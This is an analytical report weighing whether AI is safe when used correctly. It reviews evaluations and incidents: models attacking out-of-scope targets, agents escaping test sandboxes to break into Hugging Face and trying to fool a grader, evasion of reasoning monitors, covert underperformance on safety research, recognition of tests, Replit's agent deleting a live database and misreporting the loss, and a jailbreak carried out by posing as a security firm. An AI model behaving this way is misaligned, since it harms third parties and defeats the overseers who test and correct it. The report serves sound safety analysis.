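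Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a more ordinary scenario, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. If the model wavered, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. They think some reports of models resisting shutdown may also reflect conflicting instructions, because the researchers had told the models both to finish a set of maths problems and to shut down. This could well explain some of the results. Even so, an office could still have an agent that keeps paying suppliers after someone has told it to stop. The right fix depends on the cause, since better wording can resolve a conflict between two instructions but may not change a habit that training has produced.

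They don't claim that scheming is impossible. They accept that badly specified rewards can produce misaligned systems, and that the comparison with chimpanzees fails because AI models are improving quickly. The experiments they criticise used models that are now old. Their advice on method has lasted better. They recommend varying one thing at a time, measuring how often the behaviour occurs, and distinguishing propensity (what a model tends to do) from capability (what it can do).

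They also argue that a model which can do harm but is fully compliant poses a risk of a different order, because "you can tell them what to do." This is close to the popular claim, and researchers can test it by giving a model a clear instruction and seeing whether the model obeys.

### When the fault is in the training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran an experiment, later published in *Nature*, that had the controls the other studies lacked. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In their examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws.

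*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Two comparisons strengthen the result. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so neither extra training nor flawed code was enough to cause it. The models apparently responded to whether the flawed code was offered for teaching or passed off as sound. A plausible explanation is that training on the second kind of example shifts a model towards treating people badly in general, though these comparisons don't establish what changed inside the network. Summerfield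 and colleagues single out the experiment for its careful testing of when the effect appears.

If a user asks such a model how to spend a rainy afternoon and gets a harmful answer, the fault lies with whoever fine-tuned the model. The user has not misused it, and the most a more careful user could do is ignore the answer.

No sensible developer would train a product on sabotaged code, but one could more easily leave loopholes in the scoring without noticing. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models that learned to exploit such loopholes, a behavior called reward hacking, also misbehaved in other ways. The agents that put a bucket over their heads or tipped up a Lego brick had a narrow, obvious fault. If cheating on programming tasks can also make a model behave worse elsewhere, closing the loophole later may not be enough, and testing the model only on programming would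 miss part of the damage.

Many companies fine-tune a model on their own documents or code before giving it to their staff. If that material is poor, the fine-tuning could in principle damage the model's behaviour on subjects the company never thought to check. Neither experiment measured how often this happens in business, and ordinary company files are probably much less uniform than examples that researchers have selected for a single fault.

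A defender can correctly reply that people trained the AI wrongly in these cases. But that reply works only for the broad version of the claim, in which "used right" covers developers as well as users.

### Attacks outside the permitted scope

AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, published a much more recent test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. It had tested the model, then OpenAI's newest, before its public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test as a simulated security exercise in which the model was allowed to attack some software but not the rest. The test involved no live systems, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block this kind of activity, were turned off.

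Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust and depend on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 fewer times. Astra also invented fake identities and used them to deceive the software's simulated developers.

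An instruction to hack can be harmless. Companies often pay security firms to attack their systems, and the firms are supposed to leave everyone else's systems alone. Nobody had asked Astra to attack outsiders.

AISI then reworded the task to make plain that everything outside a list of local systems was off limits. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the behaviour fell substantially, but Astra still occasionally completed a full attack. Clearer instructions therefore helped a great deal, as people who believe in correct use would expect, but even instructions this explicit were not sufficient.

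Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of Astra's out-of-scope actions. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Someone defending the claim that AI is safe if people use it right can blame part of this on the set-up, since a careful employer would not let a machine answer such questions. But the same thing could easily happen in the office with the invoices, if the bookkeeper goes on holiday and leaves an automatic reply asking people to do whatever seems sensible,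 without meaning to authorise payments to strangers.

The rise from one model to the next seems to count against the third statement, that correct use stays sufficient as systems grow more capable. The increase could reflect greater skill, a greater inclination to attack, or both. Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessors, so it may complete attacks that they would have failed to finish. AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of various kinds, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. The completion rates don't separate skill from inclination, but a completed attack harms the software's owner in either case.

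A better objection is that the model was tested without its classifiers. Customers normally get the model with its safeguards on, and AISI notes that OpenAI designed them to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what paying customers would see. But it means that safety in this case depends on safeguards that the developer installs and maintains, and AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be necessary.

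### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI came to a more favourable conclusion about the same model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The figures are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's tests and safeguards.

| Situation in OpenAI's tests | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
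|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has blocked a command | Trying to get round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or a denial of access | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| An extremely hard hacking exercise | Attacking off-limits services planted nearby | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges improper actions | Following the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work, no rules on when to ask first | An unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
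| Office work, with such rules | An unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI ran these tests without its full set of safeguards and made several of the tests deliberately difficult. The office tests, for instance, had ambiguous instructions and similar files side by side, although every task had a safe solution. The failures included unauthorised payments, data leaks and messages that nobody had approved.

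Of these results, the office ones are closest to the bookkeeper's situation, and they allow a rough comparison between good instructions and good training. Adding rules on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures from 18.8% to 8.0%. Replacing it with Astra, without the rules, cut them to 3.4%. So a better-trained model helped more than better instructions did. The rules also come from OpenAI and apply by default, so users benefit without having to learn anything. Even with the rules, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. That is far too many for a payments department, though real invoices are seldom as tricky as OpenAI's test cases.

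The newer and more capable model did better on every line of the table, which also counts against the view that models are steadily getting worse. AISI's simulation weakens the third statement, but OpenAI's tests support it, or at least support the idea that developers can make newer models easier to use correctly.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile completely. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by a security company, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, though the system card includes them. The results may differ because OpenAI fixed the failures it already knew about. It developed the exercise with planted services after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Astra's score on that exercise fell to zero, whereas its improvement in ordinary office work was large but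 incomplete. OpenAI says that it didn't train Astra on copies of that test, and that it built two of the others only after training had finished. That is decent evidence that the improvement carries over to new situations, but Astra did worse in AISI's simulation, which was also a new situation.

A model that sometimes fails can also score zero. With a true failure rate of 1%, it would get through 100 independent runs without a failure about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is roughly 0.37. OpenAI warns that its score of zero came from two planted services in unusually hard exercises and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

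OpenAI's most useful test for judging ordinary use was based on coding tasks from its own employees, not an invented plot. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of these tasks and had the results checked for misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. But Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated programs wider permissions than a task needed. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively.

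This is less dramatic than blackmail but probably better evidence against the first statement, because the tasks came from people doing their jobs, many of whom must know a lot about AI. But some of them may have written careless requests, and the flags depend on a judgement of the model's written reasoning. Employees of an AI company also use models differently from how a school or a bakery would.

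### Models that recognise a test

All these figures would be misleading if a model behaved differently when it detected a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected test conditions and ran the engine more cleanly. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

The early evidence that models can tell when they are being tested was limited. Researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether they came from a test, and the models often answered correctly. Summerfield and colleagues object that recognising a test in a transcript is different from recognising that one is being tested.

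More recent evidence comes from what models write while working on a task, rather than from how they sort other people's transcripts. OpenAI looks for passages where a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It has a separate category, oversight gaming, for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The system card gives examples of both from Astra.

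A model that detects a test might behave unusually well, so that the test understates the real rate of misconduct. It might also treat the test as a game in which nobody can get hurt, and behave worse than it would with real victims. AISI calls this possible distortion the main limitation of its Astra results, and concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

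Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to tell what it is doing. OpenAI tested whether models could alter their written reasoning on request, an ability that could let them hide their actions. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows that models have the ability but doesn't show that they tend to use it.

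AISI and other groups had already been looking for signs that models sabotage safety research when a possible one turned up in ordinary research work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then built pairs of matching programming tasks and described one of each pair as safety research and the other as work on capabilities. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing.

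Because the tasks were otherwise the same, this experiment avoids the main faults that Summerfield and colleagues found in earlier work. An instruction to be careful, which a conscientious user might add, widened the gap from about six percentage points to about nine. Of the experiment's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with the popular claim. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, says there is no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. He thinks it may treat such tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. That would be more innocent than sabotage, but a user who gets poor work without an explanation can't easily correct it.

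Other models have not shown the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research in tests of four leading models. Two Claude models frequently refused to take part, which is a nuisance, but an open refusal is at least visible to the user.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model acted without permission and misreported what it had done, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. It is reasonable to put less trust in a good score when the model is more likely to know it is being tested. But one comparison between two models is not enough to support the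 blogger thezvi's inference, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that without a change of course future versions will always recognise tests.

AISI recommends using information from past incidents to design better tests, but warns that this won't reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. Before it published this advice, AISI had discovered during one of its own routine tests of hacking skills that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

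## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

AISI's discovery, on 28 July 2026, was the third of its kind in nine days. On 20 July, OpenAI had realised that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Four days later, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three other organisations. All these agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, and went after real targets that nobody had meant them to touch.

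### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, though the agents could install ordinary software from an internal store that many of them shared.

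According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the company was measuring the most its models could do. They also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its products.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, unintentionally, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents given these tasks could have reported that they were stuck, but some looked for another way to get a passing score and found that they could leave messages for one another in the shared software store. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

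Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, of which about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

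Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second program to check how they had obtained them. They spent days looking for ways to fool this checker, and attacked Hugging Face because they hoped its systems would hold clues about it. But OpenAI had never installed the checker, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

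Earlier accounts gave simpler explanations, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents were looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled the checker as the main motive for about 60% of them, and answers or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to verify these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

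The agents got in by using login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online and by exploiting weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on its production servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. They also used a customer's account at a second company and a server that somebody had rented from a third, the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its own customers' data.

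### What the agents wrote about the rules

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to believe that they misunderstood where the exercise ended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

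In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had also made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples they found were small trials. The agents reasoned almost entirely about deceiving the automatic checker, and only rarely and weakly about deceiving people.

Some of this looks like instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI system classified, 66 expressed a general interest in gaining login details or shared computing resources, which would help with nearly any task. But the thesis also predicts that agents will try to stay switched on, and several did the opposite. Coordinating agents asked others to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances, and some agreed. One that still had a very large budget of computing time concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This could make sense for an agent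 pursuing a goal it shared with the group, so it doesn't refute Bostrom, but it isn't what a simple drive to survive would lead us to expect.

A serious weakness of the investigation is that the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of both.

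### Two months of warnings

That account is fairly damaging to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as several missed signs that the models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

On 8 May an agent in training received a task about filling in a spreadsheet, with links it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to break into the software store to get online. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

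On 27 June a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store, and the people repairing it found that agents had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the store, fixed the flaws they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor the store's manufacturer had known about.

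OpenAI did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the intruder, told the police and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents four days later, after they had also attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and set off another alarm.

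### Three break-ins through an open door

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest break-in was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

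The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

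In the first case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, found the real company online, and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. The model eventually wrote in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

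Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package in a public collection that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such software for malware, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

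The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says that no model was pursuing a goal of its own. That seems right for most of each run, because the models had been told that the environment was simulated. The explanation is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also says that its latest model behaved best, but warns that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Even that model broke in before it stopped.

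### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to find out whether criminals could misuse them. The agents had to solve two hacking challenges. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, nobody had explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI had also disabled some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models.

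In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI saw signs of possibly deceptive behaviour and had not expected anything so severe.

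Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 0.004%, roughly one two-thousandth of AISI's rate, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins among runs in which the model might have found a way online, while AISI counted attempts by agents it had itself connected to the internet. Neither figure estimates how often an agent doing office work would attack a third party.

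AISI's tests began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so any tester could have known that an agent given a hacking task might look beyond its intended target. AISI noticed the unusual data transfers after three days and ended the tests.

### A deleted database at Replit

An earlier case happened during ordinary use, not in a test or a hacking task. Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from ordinary written requests, so people who can't program can make apps. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission.

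The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin he couldn't recover the data, which turned out to be false. Lemkin published the exchange, in which the agent said it had "panicked". A language model can produce that explanation because people often write it after an accident, so it reveals little about the cause.

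Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating the database used for testing an app from the one its customers use. Professional programmers had done this for decades, and it would have limited the damage from the same mistake to test data.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Everyone who gave these agents a task meant well. The table shows whether correct conduct by each of the three parties would have prevented the damage. In OpenAI's case, the company was all three parties.

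| Case | User, who set the task | Deployer, who ran the agent | Developer, who trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not by clearer wording alone, since the rules already excluded other methods. Removing impossible tasks would have helped | Yes, by stopping the tests after the warnings in May, June or July | Possibly, by not rewarding similar behaviour in training |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably, by listing which systems were in scope | Yes, by checking that the machines were offline | Partly, by training models to stop when a target proves real |
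| AISI's live tests (no known harm) | Possibly, by stating what was forbidden | Yes, by restricting where the agents could go online | Possibly, by the same training |
| Replit | Not by instruction, since he had given the right one | Yes, by keeping the live database out of reach | Possibly, by training the model to respect a freeze |

Even judged by what a competent person could have known at the time, the deployers were mostly careless. OpenAI had several warnings, Anthropic and Irregular could have tested the connection, and Replit left out a precaution that existed before the company did. So if "careless user" includes the organisation that runs the system, none of these cases refutes the claim that harm requires a malicious or careless user.

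If "people" in "safe if people use it right" means only the person who types the instruction, the Replit incident comes close to refuting the claim. Lemkin gave a clear and sensible order. He had already complained that the agent was inventing data and ignoring him, so a cautious person might have stopped using it or copied the database. But Replit was selling the product to people who had no reason to know that the agent could access their live data.

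The cases at the AI companies raise a different problem for the popular claim that AI is safe if people use it right, because the victims weren't using these agents. Training every Hugging Face employee to use AI perfectly would not have made OpenAI any more likely to act on its alarms. Correct use by people at OpenAI might have protected Hugging Face.

### Negligence or misalignment

On one reading, these were ordinary failures of engineering and supervision. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system had developed a mind or motive of its own. Fortune reported that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis of the attack, similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously finding out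 what it could do. Kapoor and Narayanan's view that existing security methods would have stopped the break-in also fits this reading.

OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. The company found that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Running agents with the instructions and software that customers get could also make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These results are preliminary and come from a company with an obvious interest in them, and a hundredfold reduction matters less when there are many agents. If half of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked something, 100 still would, and it took only one agent to set up the message board.

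The other reading is that a system that keeps pursuing its task past the limits makes every configuration error dangerous, and companies make such errors constantly. Most software with too much access never uses the excess, but OpenAI's agents searched for gaps. After OpenAI closed the ones it knew about, the agents found another in about two days.

Evidence from training strengthens this reading. When OpenAI searched its old records, it found that agents had probed forbidden infrastructure more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the attack. In one task, an agent received a request that any office worker might make, to publish a post with a particular time on it on an imitation social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time there. This was reward hacking,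 and the reward the agent received made similar behaviour more likely in future.

The attack on Hugging Face was misalignment by the definition used in this report. The agents could have given up on their impossible tasks and said so, and many wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. They were trying to pass a test by means that the people who set it didn't want, which doesn't imply that they had some private ambition. The attack also involved negligence by OpenAI, which had seen smaller versions of the same behaviour for two months and had trained the model in a way that encouraged it. Anthropic's cases are more mixed, since false information about the internet explains much of what the models did. AISI's agents had no explicit limits to break, so it is harder to say what they disobeyed.

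The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers study what caused the worst ones. That would help show how much of the problem is due to training and how much to the set-up. Most of the evidence on both currently comes from the companies' own investigations.

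None of these incidents shows that an assistant processing invoices is likely to attack a bank. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all told their agents to hack something, so hacking something else was a much smaller departure from their instructions. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to sell. The spreadsheet, social media post and Replit incidents are better evidence about everyday work. In the first two, agents with harmless tasks tried to break through a barrier because they couldn't finish otherwise, although both were in training and neither is known to have hurt anyone outside OpenAI. Only the Replit agent was working for a paying customer.

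Ordinary customers also have safeguards that the testers had removed, but they are less likely than the testers to notice when a safeguard fails. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI employ some of the world's leading specialists in how AI agents behave, but Anthropic still took about three months to discover that its models had broken into someone else's computers.

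## Records and trials of deliberate misuse

Fraudsters, spies and bullies also do harm with AI, but unlike the testers at OpenAI and Anthropic, they do it deliberately. Their actions are the strongest evidence for Vance and Franzen's view that people are the danger. Most of the evidence on misuse comes from press reports and the AI companies' own investigations, and some comes from an experiment that measured how much AI helps beginners with difficult laboratory work.

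### What the incident collections show

The largest curated record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Most of the cases come from the press. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a project that has used a language model to sort about 1,600 of these incidents by cause, intent and type of harm.

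The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest category, ahead of AI system failures and limitations. An earlier edition, the *AI Incident Tracker*, attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. The project's timeline shows that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to people rather than to AI.

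Over the same years, the share of incidents caused by AI systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell, but this doesn't mean that the systems failed less often. If the press reported 100 such failures every year while the number of frauds it reported rose from 50 to 200 a year, failures would fall from two thirds of the total to one third.

The figures for cause are harder to interpret than the figures for intent. The AI Incident Database's provisional classification of 988 incidents names AI as the main cause of 699 and people as the main cause of 281. This is weaker evidence against Vance than it looks. Of the same incidents, 416 count as intentional, so at least 127 must be both intentional and attributed to AI. This is probably because the definition of an AI cause includes "generating harmful content". If a fraudster orders a fake video of a celebrity, the harm can still be attributed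 to the software that made it. The figures for intent are therefore a better guide to misuse, though they don't separate malicious acts from other deliberate ones, such as a company knowingly using a biased system.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Most of the malicious incidents are fairly ordinary crimes. In the earlier edition of the MIT tracker, 329 of 426 fell into the category of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes humiliating and sexual images. The news site Cybernews counted 179 incidents involving deepfakes among the database's 346 from 2025, slightly more than half (reported in TechRound, 2026).

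*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers more recent cases, including 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 involved scams and impersonation, 25 political influence and 12 sexual abuse with synthetic images. A man in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis recommend a cryptocurrency scheme. Fraudsters reportedly sent the owners of lost dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and asked for money to pay the vet. In Tasmania, school students reportedly made pornographic images of female classmates.

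These numbers can't be converted into crime rates or total losses. Some of the 148 incidents happened years ago, and the selection depends on what the editor was looking for. At least 15 come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched its press for cases that foreign media had missed. The number of AI incidents also depends heavily on who is counting and what they include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that scans news coverage automatically and also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. It lists about 19,349 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many as the MIT project has classified.

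### Risks that people write about

People often cite the MIT AI Risk Repository alongside these collections, but it records the dangers of AI that reports and papers list, not events. A risk that has never harmed anybody can therefore appear in it more often than a crime that happens every day.

The 2025 update of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) attributes almost equal shares of the risks to people and to AI. The first version, whose figures MIT Sloan gives, attributed a larger share to AI and a smaller share to people.

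| What was coded | Caused by people | Caused by AI | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 988 incidents (AI Incident Database) | 28% | 71% | 42% | 57% |
| First repository version, August 2024 | 34% | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| 1,612 risks in the repository, 2025 | 39% | 41% | 34% | 35% |

The remainder in each row is ambiguous or has another cause. The share attributed to AI fell by ten percentage points between the two versions of the repository, which were less than a year apart. It fell because the compilers added 22 documents whose writers had different concerns, not because AI had become safer.

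The newest edition of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The compilers could code 1,480 of them by cause, and put 21% of those under "other" because the source was unclear or the risk came from people and AI together. They acknowledge that many risks arise from a combination of human decisions and AI behaviour, which the documents seldom discuss. The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to attribute to either people or AI alone.

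The repository shows how experts divide their attention. In the 2025 version, malicious use made up 16% of the risks, and AI pursuing its own goals made up 7%. These percentages don't measure how likely those harms are.

### Why misuse is easier to count

The incident collections have another problem, which matters more for this dispute, because they probably miss more failures by AI systems themselves than crimes committed with AI. A woman who loses her savings to a cloned voice knows she has been robbed. Her bank and the police can investigate, and a journalist has a victim, a sum of money and a recognisable crime to report. If an AI agent at her insurance company closes complaints without solving them, the customers may blame a lazy clerk, and the company may be pleased with its figures. Even an engineer who finds the fault may record it as a bug without asking whether the agent could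 have done the job properly.

Suppose misuse and misalignment each cause 100 harmful incidents in a year, and the press reports half of the misuse cases but only one in 20 of the misalignment cases. A database would then contain 50 cases of misuse and five of misalignment, so misuse would make up 91% of its cases even though the two were equally common. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a large gap is plausible, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins.

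Some misalignment does get reported. Atherton's list includes a report that in February 2026 an agent built with the program OpenClaw tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Unlike most people, she was well placed to recognise what was happening.

Misuse goes unreported too. Victims of sexual deepfakes may be too ashamed or frightened to tell anyone, and a fraudulent email written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person. In an earlier roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026), the database's editor describes the collection as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". The database can also overcount AI misuse. Often nobody has confirmed that the criminal used AI, so the words "purportedly" and "reportedly" appear throughout the incident titles.

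Better investigations would reduce the bias. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code of practice required companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root causes, but that the European Union had not yet described how to do the analysis. Without that guidance, investigators can easily stop at "someone misused it", even when the system also did something its developer should have prevented.

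The collections are therefore good evidence that deliberate misuse is common and growing, at least among the harms that reach the news, but they do little to show that misalignment is rare.

### The GTG-1002 espionage case

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, so they can see some misuse that never reaches the press. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its AI programming tool, and two months later it described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

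Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with some. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect similar attacks.

The group got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security company doing defensive tests, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic estimates that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

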